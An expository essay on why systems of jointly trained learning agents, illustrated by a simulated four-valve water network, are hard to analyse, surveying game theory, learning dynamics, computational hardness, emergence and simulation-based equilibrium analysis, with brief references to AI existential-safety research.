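# Why systems of learning agents are hard to analyse, and what simulation-based equilibrium analysis can show

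## Learned behaviour and the argument that it is harder to analyse

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) builds a group of automatic controllers by training them together. Engineers place several programs in an environment, usually a simulated one, and score each program on the results of its actions. The programs begin by acting more or less at random, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts them to raise their scores. Researchers have tried the method on traffic signals, platoons of vehicles, power grids and water networks. Nobody writes down the behaviour that training produces, so people can't find out what the group will do by reading its instructions.

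### Agents, policies and games

In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) simulated a small water network, which illustrates the basic terms. Four valves draw on one treatment plant, and each serves a sector such as farming or industry. The program that controls each valve is an *agent*, which means it observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It observes how much water is left in the plant and how much it has piped so far, and it can open or close the valve. Its *reward* depends on how much water it delivers. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, for instance "open with probability 0.9 while the plant is more than half full". Training produces a *learned policy*, which is usually a neural network rather than a rule written in words.

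Training pushes agent $i$ towards a high expected total reward over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a litre delivered 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a litre delivered now. A valve that closes so that the plant can refill therefore gives up reward immediately and recovers it only through later, discounted deliveries. Pretorius and colleagues also let the designer add a fraction of the neighbours' rewards to the sum, which changes which actions earn a valve the most reward.

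A *Markov game* is the standard model of several agents acting step by step in a shared, changing state, each with its own reward. It consists of the agents, the possible states, each agent's actions and reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and everyone's actions. "Markov" means that, given the present state and actions, earlier history does not affect what happens next. In the water network, the present level in the plant, the inflow and the open valves determine the next level. Agents in engineered systems often see only part of the state, and the valves in this network also exchange information with their neighbours.

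A *profile* is a list that says which policy each agent uses: valves 1 and 2 draw freely, say, while valves 3 and 4 hold back. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. How far a profile falls short of that is its *regret*. In the notation of Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, agent $i$'s regret at profile $\sigma$ is

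$$\epsilon_i(\sigma)=\max_{s_i'}\,u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's payoff, $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for what all the others do, and $s_i'$ runs over the strategies the agent could switch to. The regret of the whole profile is the largest of these individual figures, and at an exact Nash equilibrium it is zero.

A made-up game between two valves illustrates the definitions. Each cell lists valve 1's payoff first, then valve 2's.

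| | Valve 2 holds back | Valve 2 draws freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Valve 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Valve 1 draws freely** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both valves hold back, either one can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching alone, so the regret of that profile is 1. If both draw freely, a valve that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so the regret is zero and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Both valves would do better if both held back, but equilibrium depends only on whether any agent can gain by switching alone, not on how well the group does.

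A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the definition does not single out one of them. It also describes players who are rational and well informed. In *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, a 2003 introduction to the field, Vidal says that game theorists did not necessarily devise such solution concepts to explain machine-learning agents, but recommends them as a useful tool.

### A valve with a written rule and a valve with a trained network

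Water engineers have long automated valves without any learning. EPANET's *Input keywords*, a page from the manual for a widely used water network simulator, gives the example `LINK 12 CLOSED IF NODE 23 ABOVE 20`. This line is the whole controller, and it closes link 12 when the level in tank 23 exceeds 20 feet.

A network may contain many such lines, and they can interact, but an engineer can search and read them to find which ones could shut a given pipe. US EPA's *Water network controls*, the documentation of a Python package that reproduces EPANET's rules, uses a sample network with eighteen controls. A few lines of code pick out the two that mention pipe 330. One closes the pipe when the level in tank 1 falls below 5.21 metres, and the other opens it again when the level rises above 5.82 metres. If two controls conflict, the one with the higher priority applies.

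In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020) trained agents to run traffic signals and vehicle platoons. Pretorius and colleagues took six of the seven algorithms they used from that work. Each agent's network has one layer that encodes incoming information and one recurrent layer, called an LSTM, that carries a memory from one step to the next. Both layers have 64 units. The networks are tiny by current standards, but an LSTM layer of 64 units with 64 inputs has about 33,000 adjustable numbers. Training ran for a million steps and took about 30 hours on an ordinary processor.

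The result is a file of numbers with no threshold to look up. An engineer can enter any water level and see whether the valve opens, which isn't possible with most human operators. But each trial shows only what happens in that case, and because the controller has memory, the same level can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

### The argument

Pretorius and colleagues spread their argument across the introduction, the methods and the closing statement on broader impact. It is set out in order below.

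1. The operating behaviour of a MARL system depends completely on the policies that its agents have learned. In this it differs from a traditional rule-based system.
2. Those policies are products of the agents' interaction in an environment, and they depend on the *information structure* that the designer chose: what the agents share with each other, by what protocol and over which network.
3. As multi-agent systems rely more on complex learned behaviour, they become more difficult to analyse.
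4. Such systems could come to run safety-critical operations, such as transport, or to manage resources that people need to live, such as water.
5. Designers therefore need ways to find the incentives that govern the agents' interactions and the operation of the system as a whole.

These statements differ in kind. Premise 1 describes how engineers build such systems and is nearly true by definition, at least where no written rules remain in the controller.

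Premise 2 is empirical, and researchers can test it by holding the environment fixed, changing the information structure, retraining the agents and comparing the results. Pretorius and colleagues do this for the water network with seven algorithms. Under one, the valves share nothing. Under others, each valve also receives its neighbours' observations or policies, and in a third group the valves exchange messages whose content is learned. That group includes NeurComm, a protocol introduced by Chu and colleagues, in which each agent learns to send messages that improve the control performance of all the others. One agent's score is therefore used to adjust another agent's network. The choice of information structure very likely changes the learned policies, but only experiment can show how.

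Premise 3 combines an empirical generalisation with a forecast. The generalisation is that more learning makes analysis harder. One could test this today with a measure of difficulty, such as the number of simulated runs an analyst needs to predict the group's behaviour to a given accuracy. Pretorius and colleagues propose no such measure and treat the point as evident. The forecast, made in 2020, is that systems will rely more on learned behaviour.

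Premise 4 is a carefully worded forecast. Pretorius and colleagues write that the systems "could be deployed" in such roles, and elsewhere that wider deployment is likely and that they "envision" it. Their evidence came from demonstrations, such as that of Chu and colleagues, who ran their traffic signals in a simulator on a map of 28 intersections in Monaco. Whether operators have since put such controllers into service is a separate question.

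The fifth statement is a recommendation that relies on a further observation about how these systems fail. Everyone notices when a critical system breaks down completely, but a group of agents that has settled into a wasteful or unequal equilibrium keeps working. The valves open and close, water flows, and no alarm goes off. Pretorius and colleagues report finding such equilibria even in their very simplified network, and consider this kind of failure subtler and harder to detect than a collapse.

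Designers turn to MARL in the hope that the agents will discover solutions much more efficient than anything an engineer would have written. Some researchers go further and suppose that competition and cooperation among agents keep generating new problems, and with them new solutions, without anyone setting the tasks (the "autocurriculum" hypothesis). Pretorius and colleagues write that systems managing vital resources will have to be highly adaptable. They acknowledge that MARL offers this adaptability but makes the systems "far more difficult to analyse and understand".

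Incentives matter here because each valve's training rewards it for its own deliveries, while all the valves draw on the same plant. The group's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which behaviour earns each valve the most reward, given what the others do. Game theory addresses this kind of question, but its classical tools start from a game whose moves and payoffs are already written out, as in the table above. In the prisoner's dilemma, the moves are already labelled as confessing or staying quiet. A valve has no single move that counts as cooperating. Holding back is a pattern spread over hundreds of openings and closings, and nobody has a table of its payoffs.

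Wellman and colleagues write that, in practice, analysts have managed to specify games formally only when the games are artificial, such as board and card games, or highly stylised versions of real situations. Pretorius and colleagues therefore use *empirical game-theoretic analysis* (EGTA), which estimates the payoffs by simulation and then solves the estimated game.

### What "growing reliance" can mean

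The phrase "increasingly reliant on learned complex behaviour" covers at least three developments. A system can change greatly in one of these ways without changing in the others, and premise 3 might hold for only some of them.

**More of the behaviour is learned.** The two applications in Chu and colleagues' study differ in how much the learned policy controls. In the vehicle platoon, a written formula computes each car's acceleration within fixed limits on headway, speed and acceleration. The learned policy only chooses among four combinations of settings for the formula, which determine how strongly the car responds to the gap ahead and to differences in speed. At the traffic signals, the learned policy picks the signal phase itself, though from a predefined set and with a fixed two seconds of yellow before any red. The policy has more direct control in the water network, where it opens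 and closes the valves itself. Even a small learned part can matter a good deal. Although the formula computes the acceleration, Chu and colleagues found that collision-free driving was hard for the agents to learn, and they attribute the wide spread in the platoon's scores to the penalty for collisions.

**More agents learn.** The water network has four learning agents, the platoon eight, and the traffic experiments 25 and 28. Eight vehicles with four options each have 65,536 joint choices every tenth of a second, and the 25 signals of the artificial street grid, with five phases each, have about $3 \times 10^{17}$. These are too many combinations to check one by one, but agents with written rules would have just as many. When agents learn, each one's policy also develops in response to the others. A valve that learns alongside three with written rules trains with fixed partners, but if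 all four learn, each trains with partners whose behaviour is also changing.

Test results are harder to rely on when agents keep learning in service. If a policy is frozen, a test result from March still describes the same controller in June, provided that conditions have not changed. If a town's valves go on learning while they supply it, the March result describes policies that are no longer in use. Chu and colleagues froze their policies after training and then evaluated them over another 50 episodes. Pretorius and colleagues likewise estimate payoffs by running policies that have finished learning. They may well have learning in service in mind when they speak of adaptability, but they do not say whether the agents would adapt in service or in a fresh round of training beforehand. Their experiments cover only frozen policies.

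### "Build first, understand later"

The concern is older than deep learning. Vidal warned that a designer had to choose the learning algorithm carefully, or the system's behaviour would be "unpredictable and often undesirable". Vidal hoped that tools from game theory and neighbouring fields would help to predict that behaviour.

In June 2020, the same year as the water study, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave a similar warning about much higher stakes. They survey 29 directions of technical research and consider how each might affect the risk of human extinction. They state that the AI systems of the time posed no such risk, and they present their scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts.

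One of the 29 directions concerns the relationships that form between agents in a group. Critch and Krueger doubt that the usual labels, "cooperative" and "competitive", are enough to describe these relationships. In their example, Alice insists on reviewing every office newsletter before Bob sends it out, and Bob thinks the review is unnecessary. Alice may distrust Bob's judgement or his loyalty, or she may trust him entirely and simply want others to know that she has approved the newsletter. Her behaviour would look the same in each case. Critch and Krueger ask what other properties of such relationships researchers could measure to understand and predict a multi-agent system. They think an institution that deploys several powerful systems at once would need this knowledge to be confident about the systems' combined behaviour, including whether they might drift into open conflict or form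 an unexpected coalition.

Critch and Krueger criticise the easiest way to study multi-agent systems, which is to build interesting ones with whatever kind of AI is leading at the moment and classify the behaviour that emerges. They write that "build first, understand later" will become "increasingly unsatisfying and unsafe as AI technology improves", especially if AI ever comes near what they call *prepotence*. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. They also cite a 2017 observation by Bansal and colleagues that agents trained by competing against each other can develop behaviour far more complex than their training environment.

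Critch and Krueger's remedy partly overlaps with that of Pretorius and colleagues. They want a method that will carry over to kinds of machine learning not yet invented, and suggest that a first-principles approach in the language of game theory or economics may be necessary "as a complement to empirical work". EGTA uses the language of game theory, but applies it to agents that somebody has already built and trained. Pretorius and colleagues adapted their method for the water network from a 2017 study by Leibo and colleagues of how trained agents behave in two-player social dilemmas, which Critch and Krueger give as an example of building first. Pretorius and colleagues would have designers use EGTA to understand the systems they make. Critch and Krueger would presumably count this as a step in the right direction, but ask for theory that also applies to future kinds of machine learning.

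*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes up the concern for language models, arguing that making each model safe is not enough to make a group of them safe. As in the game of the two valves, agents that each choose well for themselves can still leave everyone worse off, as happens in an arms race or the depletion of a common resource. The paper cites Critch and Krueger, among others, for the point that making a group safe will therefore take deliberate effort.

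## Why the behaviour of a group cannot be read off its agents

An engineer could inspect every weight in the water network's four valves and replay any moment of their training, and still be unable to predict how the valves will behave together. Some of the causes affect any neural network, others arise only when agents learn together, and a few affect any group of interacting programs, including those that follow written rules.

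### Policies stored as weights

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two things that people may fail to understand about a neural network: which real-world patterns the trained network encodes (*prediction opacity*), and how and why its weights changed during training (*learning opacity*). Even designers with full access to the training process face learning opacity, so secrecy can't explain it. Stein and Raidl attribute it to the way training works.

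Training changes each weight $w_i$ a little at a time:

$$w_i^{(n+1)}=w_i^{(n)}-\eta\,\big(g_w\mathcal{L}(w^{(n)},x,y)\big)_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error on an example $x$ with the correct answer $y$, $g_w$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient depends on all the current weights, so each weight influences how the others change. This feedback makes it hard to derive a useful theory of how a realistic network's weights will develop, so researchers mostly have to run the training and watch.

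Small changes to the training data can also have large effects. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too slight for people to see, flipped the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The evidence on starting conditions is less direct, because it compares different methods of drawing the initial weights rather than tiny changes to the weights themselves. One network learned its task with one method but failed to converge with another that differed in a single parameter. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that it is debatable whether this is a small change.

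Engineers often can't predict, even roughly, what effect a training choice will have until they try it. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this unpredictability can't be removed, because removing the feedback and the sensitivity would change how networks learn. Their analysis covers single networks trained on labelled examples. A valve's network changes through similar updates, but its training data come from its own actions and those of the other valves.

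### A moving target

The simplest way to train a group is to let each agent treat the others as part of its surroundings. For agent $i$, the probability that action $a_i$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$P_i^t(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^t(a_j\mid s)$$

The term $P$ on the right describes the environment and stays fixed. The term $\pi_j^t(a_j\mid s)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes action $a_j$ in state $s$ at time $t$ in training. The sum averages over the actions the other agents might take, so the average shifts as they learn. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*.

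Suppose the plant is nearly empty and will run dry if two valves open at once. Early in training, valve 2 opens in this situation one time in five, and valve 1 learns that opening is fairly safe. Later, valve 2 opens nine times in ten, so opening valve 1 nearly always empties the plant. What valve 1 learned is now out of date, even though the pipes have not changed. When valve 1 adjusts, valve 2's policy goes out of date too. The standard convergence proofs for a single learning agent assume that the probabilities on the left of the formula stay fixed.

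Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the conditions under which such agents coordinate. The agents use independent Q-learning, so each one learns to estimate how much reward every available action will eventually bring, and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. They move around a square grid towards a single goal. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.005 points for each step. Yamaguchi varied the side of the grid from 8 to 32 cells and the density from one agent per 32 cells to one per 2 cells, and the groups ranged from 2 to 288 agents. Yamaguchi ran each of the 19 combinations of size and density with 50 random seeds, for up to 1,500 training episodes per seed.

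Yamaguchi recorded how often all the agents in a group reached the goal, and how much the agents' prediction errors varied during training. This variation indirectly indicates how strongly the agents' effective environment was shifting. On small grids with few agents, the groups coordinated and training was stable. On larger or more crowded grids, success fell towards zero and agents became jammed or disordered. Between these extremes, coordination was intermittent. With 16 agents on a 16-by-16 grid, arrival times quickly converged and joint success rose smoothly. With 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered, although the grid was only half as crowded.

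The boundaries between these regimes call for some caution because success required every agent to arrive, so the success rate would fall in larger groups even if each agent were just as competent. If each agent independently arrived 98% of the time, a pair would succeed in 96% of episodes and a group of 288 in 0.3%. Episodes also ended once the group's total reward reached 0.8 times the number of agents. If Yamaguchi applied that rule in the tests too, many episodes with large groups would have stopped before the last agents arrived. The paper also describes instability inconsistently. The main text calls the jammed regime unstable, but the appendix reports that prediction errors there varied little, which counts as high stability under Yamaguchi's definition. Still, the same algorithm produced groups that coordinated, wavered or failed, and Yamaguchi had to run it to find out where each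 would happen.

### Several equilibria, and signals without shared meaning

Even when agents learn to behave in a stable way, the game may not determine which stable behaviour they reach. Suppose two valves share a pump that can serve only one of them at a time. Valve 1 could take the odd steps and valve 2 the even ones, or the other way round. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, and even complete knowledge of the game doesn't let an analyst predict which one a given pair will adopt. That depends on chance events early in training, which come from the *random seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator.

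*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which chance split the outcomes almost evenly between two equilibria that looked the same in the results. One agent, the sender, observes a state, red or green, and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and then opens or closes a switch. Each state has one right action, which earns both agents 1 point each, and the wrong action loses them 1 point each. The agents don't know in advance which action is right, and the sender never sees what the receiver did. Agents serve in both roles, invent signals as they need them, and come to favour the uses that have brought reward.

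Kondylidis and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds with two agents and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. By the end, the pairs earned the maximum reward and used about two signals, the minimum. The two agents used the signals in the same way in 40% of the repetitions and in exactly opposite ways in another 40%. In the table's example, red means open the switch and green means close it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
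|---|---|---|
| **Sends "ba" when the state is** | red | green |
| **On receiving "ba"** | closes the switch | opens the switch |

B correctly opens the switch when A sends "ba" for red, and A correctly closes it when B sends "ba" for green. But if A received "ba" for red, it would wrongly close the switch. The pair has settled on one convention for messages from A to B and the opposite one for messages from B to A, and nothing in a two-agent game forces the conventions to match. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a *successful misunderstanding*.

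When a third agent joined, average reward fell to 0.62 over the first hundred rounds and had recovered only to 0.80 after 10,000. The pairs with a shared code adapted to the newcomer, while those with opposite codes could not. With opposite codes, the newcomer should open the switch if "ba" came from A and close it if "ba" came from B, but these agents learn what to do with a signal regardless of who sent it.

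Groups of three that all talked to each other from the start almost never developed the problem. Their signals matched, they misunderstood each other in only 2% of rounds, and they took in a fourth agent with hardly any lasting loss. Group size alone did not prevent the problem. When Kondylidis and colleagues stopped two of the three from talking to each other, the group again earned nearly the maximum reward while misunderstanding each other half the time. Once all three could talk, average reward dropped to about 0.7 and stayed there. A version with four agents and similar restrictions had a similar result.

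A control network in which only neighbours exchange messages may contain no three agents that all talk to each other. The result doesn't carry over directly to the valves, because they all observe the same plant and NeurComm adjusts one valve's messages according to the others' scores. But an operator still can't conclude from good performance that the agents share a code. If they don't, the operator may find out only after replacing a controller.

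### Feedback that magnifies small differences

The *logistic map*, a simple model of how a population changes from one generation to the next, illustrates how feedback can defeat prediction even when nothing is hidden:

$$x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

In an example from Stein and Raidl with the growth rate $r$ set to 4, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.53049 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.99577. Someone who knows the rule exactly but measures the starting value only to the nearest hundredth can't predict the tenth generation.

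Agents that learn together can form a similar loop. If one valve happens to open slightly more often early on, its neighbours will more often find the plant low on water. They may then learn to take water whenever it is available, which makes holding back even less worthwhile for the first valve.

Yamaguchi tested the role of small differences by removing them. The agents in the main experiment were less independent than their algorithm's name suggests, because they shared a network and learned from the same store of experience. Only the identification number in each agent's input allowed them to behave differently. Without these numbers, success was the same at every density, and the coordinated and fragile regimes both disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small, persistent differences between agents drive the shifting that destabilises training.

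However, the numbers may have had another function, because they let agents take on different roles. Without them, the groups lost their coordination along with their instability. The test also cannot show that the moving target vanished, because when training changes a shared policy, each agent still faces partners who behave differently from before. Yamaguchi ran this version only on the two smaller grids, with 25 seeds.

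### Why nobody can simply compute the answer

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but his theorem does not give analysts a method for calculating equilibria directly.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) explains that these are problems for which a parity or fixed-point argument guarantees a solution but nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A typical one involves a vast number of points that arrows join into paths, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. A path with a known start must end somewhere, but following the arrows to its end could take longer than any computer can run. With three players, finding an exact equilibrium is among the hardest problems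 in another class, FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts.

Engineers could accept an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody gains more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by switching. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the best efficient algorithm for two players guarantees an $\epsilon$ of about 0.31. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it from one third. This is still a loose standard. In the earlier game between two valves, payoffs ran from 0 to 4 and holding back together had a regret of 1, or 0.25 after rescaling. Since 0.25 is below 0.31, holding back together would count as an approximate equilibrium at this level, although each valve could clearly gain by switching.

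Much better guarantees are probably out of reach. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that an algorithm needs roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps to find a profile with regret below some fixed $\epsilon$ in a two-player game with $n$ strategies per player. With a thousand strategies that is about $10^{30}$ steps, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants. The proof assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which roughly means that no method for the path problem is dramatically faster than exhaustive search. Under the same assumption, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show that for any tolerated regret short of the whole range of payoffs, there is some number of players at which finding such a profile becomes intractable.

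These results have held up through 2026. Deng and colleagues mention two recent preprints, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic's model Claude, that report refutations of the general Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a different problem. But the reported algorithms save only a modest factor in the exponent, and the version for PPAD already allowed savings of that size, so they do not directly contradict it. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) adds another hardness result. The work began with a request to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, either to prove that the standard algorithm for approximate equilibria is optimal or to find a faster one. After some encouragement, the model produced a proof of hardness.

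These hardness results concern the worst case, and computers solve many small games quickly, including the kind that analysts build from simulations. The results matter here mainly for what they imply about learning, because a group of learning agents also carries out a computation. If such groups always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, each requiring little computation, then running a group would be an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria, which nobody has found.

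### Why learning may never settle

Cycling needs only two players with two choices each. Suppose both choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of choosing heads exceed one half. Player 1's expected payoff is $4xy$ and player 2's is $-4xy$. If each takes a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that raises its own payoff, then

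$$x_{t+1}=x_t+4\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-4\eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding these gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+16\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows at every step, by about 2% if $\eta$ is 0.05. The players spiral away from the equilibrium until one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1. Each step is a sensible improvement against the other player's previous strategy, but the other player has moved by then.

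*Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) notes that the time average of play can converge in some games where the play itself does not. This is little help to a water operator, who needs enough water in the plant every day, not just on average.

Learning can follow a regular cycle, but it can also be chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow until behaviour can no longer be predicted. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in rock-paper-scissors, in work summarised in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007). The players' strategies neither approached the equilibrium nor settled into any other pattern. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos with only two choices per player, for agents that learn from rewards or from beliefs about their opponent. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*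 (2021) cites a theorem by Flokas and colleagues that, under a large family of standard algorithms, an equilibrium in which at least one player randomises is unstable in effectively all games.

Learning tends to be less likely to converge when a game has more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and calculated the range of settings in which learning converges to a fixed point. That range shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows, and they suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

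Other learning rules converge much more reliably on random games. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) considers games that have a *pure* equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. In all but a vanishingly small fraction of these games, players almost surely reach such an equilibrium under a simple rule in which they switch to their best reply to what the others are doing, but sometimes stay put. In the study by Sanders and colleagues, players instead adjust their strategies gradually. Convergence thus depends on the learning rule as well as the game. Little can be inferred from either result about a particular water network, because its payoffs are far from random.

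*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) clarifies what theory rules out. No known learning rule both takes little computation at each step and is certain to reach an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. A 2023 theorem describes a game in which no rule, however much computation it uses, converges to exactly the set of equilibria. But that game, which has three strategies per player, relies on numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and the theorem uses a very demanding definition of convergence.

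Under a looser definition, a rule can succeed by having players pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they must first compute where the equilibrium is, which is the hard problem they were supposed to avoid. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps works in every game, even if it may take exponentially many steps, unless all PPAD problems are easy to solve. They prove comparable results for two families of rules, but the general conjecture remains open. An operator therefore can't assume that a group of learners will reach an equilibrium, though in many games it will.

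### Surprises from written rules

Learning is not necessary for a group to behave in ways that nobody intended. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define an emergent property in terms of a specification $F$, a test that is true if behaviour meets the requirements and false otherwise. A group with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ and joint policy $\pi$ has an emergent property if

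$$F(\pi)\neq F(\pi_1)\wedge\dots\wedge F(\pi_N)$$

A group may fail even though each agent passes on its own. Altmann and colleagues trace this to how designers specify behaviour. A designer has a global specification in mind, such as "everyone reaches their target quickly", but can only approximate it with local ones by choosing what each agent observes and what earns it reward. Emergence occurs when behaviour satisfies all the local specifications but violates the global one. A policy may also fall short of its own local specification, but that happens in single-agent systems too.

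Altmann and colleagues show this with two agents on a grid. In one layout, the agents must work together to collect coins. One agent starts equally far from two coins and may head for the one that its partner will reach first. It then follows its partner from coin to coin and collects nothing. In the other layout, the agents must pass through the same door in opposite directions. They arrive together and block each other until the run reaches its 30-step limit.

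The same failures occurred with two very different kinds of agent. One kind learned by reinforcement, with each agent trained separately. The other followed a hand-written planning procedure that works out a short route without learning. In 15 of 20 random arrangements of the coins, both kinds showed the chasing behaviour. Failure was likely in this setting because neither kind took its partner into account. But the comparison is still useful because both kinds faced the same task, and the failures appeared whether or not the agents learned.

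A much larger example occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, concluded that a program selling futures contracts played a central role. It sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Others have disputed how much of the crash this explains. The selling rule was easy to understand, but reading it would not have revealed its effect in that market.

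Written rules do make behaviour easier to explain and repair. The investigators could point to the rule about volume, as a water engineer can look up the two controls that mention pipe 330. Altmann and colleagues fixed their planners by changing the formula for the cost of each step, and could work out from the formula which routes would then have a lower cost. For the learning agents at the door, they added a target that sent one agent on a detour. They had to include reaching this target in the training, which converged with only six of ten random seeds.

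### What interaction adds, and which kind of reliance matters

Engineers can freeze the policy of a single neural-network controller, test it in many conditions and expect it to behave the same way once installed, even though the network is opaque. In a group, a test of one agent is valid only for the partners it had during the test. The agents at the door had each learned a good route alone, but failed as soon as they met. The pairs with opposite codes performed perfectly until a new agent arrived. Testing the whole group gives results that are valid only for that group, and retraining with another seed may produce a different group.

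Pretorius and colleagues' argument about growing reliance on learning is strongest for agents that keep learning while in service. The moving-target formula and the results on cycles and chaos then apply to the system while it supplies a town. If operators freeze the policies, as Pretorius and colleagues did, learning can no longer upset the system in operation, but the question remains which equilibrium, if any, the agents had reached when training stopped.

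There is also good evidence that analysis gets harder as more agents learn, although it doesn't always. Sanders and colleagues derive this for random games, and Yamaguchi's results for larger groups support it, subject to the reservations about how Yamaguchi measured success. But who interacts with whom can matter more than how many agents there are. In the signalling experiment, a third agent that talked to both of the others made the code almost uniform, and so easier for an outsider to read.

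The evidence is weakest for the idea that analysis gets harder as learning controls more of each agent's behaviour. Stein and Raidl give reasons to expect this, but they discuss single networks, and Altmann and colleagues found the same failures without learning. None of these studies varies the learned share while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could do this with the four valves by comparing how hard two versions are to predict, one in which a learned policy sets the thresholds of a written rule and one in which it opens the valves directly.

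## Turning a simulation into a game that can be solved

An engineer who can't predict what four trained valves will do together can still run them and measure how much water each one delivers. Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) starts from such measurements. The analyst runs different combinations of policies in a simulator, records the payoff each agent receives, and builds a table like the one for the two valves that hold back or draw freely. The analyst can then apply the ordinary tools of game theory to the table.

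### The real system, the simulator and the table

A real town's water supply involves ageing pipes, unexpected droughts and farmers who call the control room. The simulator that Pretorius and colleagues used has only four valves, a plant and an inflow. The table, or *empirical game*, lists only the policies and the average payoffs for each combination of them.

Wellman and colleagues call the situation of interest the *underlying game* and describe how the table departs from it. The simulator is only a model of that situation. The table usually covers a small fraction of the policies the simulator could run, and its payoffs are averages over noisy runs. The table also usually leaves out time, so a run with hundreds of openings and closings becomes a single move, in which each agent picks a policy at the start and later receives a payoff.

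More runs make the averages more accurate, and more training can supply missing policies. Neither helps if the simulator omits a leak that exists in the real network, because every run will omit it too. Analysts who need to keep some information about timing can use a variant that stores the empirical game as a tree, described in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), but most work so far uses tables.

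### The procedure

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose candidates | Trained networks, written rules or both | A short list of policies for each agent |
| Simulate | A profile and a number of runs | Each agent's total reward in each run |
| Average | The rewards from all runs | A payoff table |
| Solve | The payoff table | One or more equilibria of the table |
| Compute regret | An equilibrium and the payoffs from switching | The most that any agent could gain by switching |
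| Extend | New policies or further runs | A larger or more accurate table, ready to solve again |

The candidate policies can be anything the simulator can run. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation in social dilemmas, each player's move is to choose a language model to play for it. The analysis uses only the candidates' payoffs, so it can be applied to policies whose inner workings nobody understands.

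Suppose the analyst runs profile $s$ a total of $m$ times, and agent $i$ earns $r_i^{(k)}(s)$ in run $k$. The estimated payoff is

$$\hat u_i(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}r_i^{(k)}(s)$$

The hat marks an estimate, which carries some sampling error.

Solving the table means finding a profile in which every agent already plays a *best response* to the others. Agent $i$'s best responses to $\sigma_{-i}$ are the strategies that earn it the most:

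$$BR_i(\sigma_{-i})=\arg\max_{\sigma_i}u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})$$

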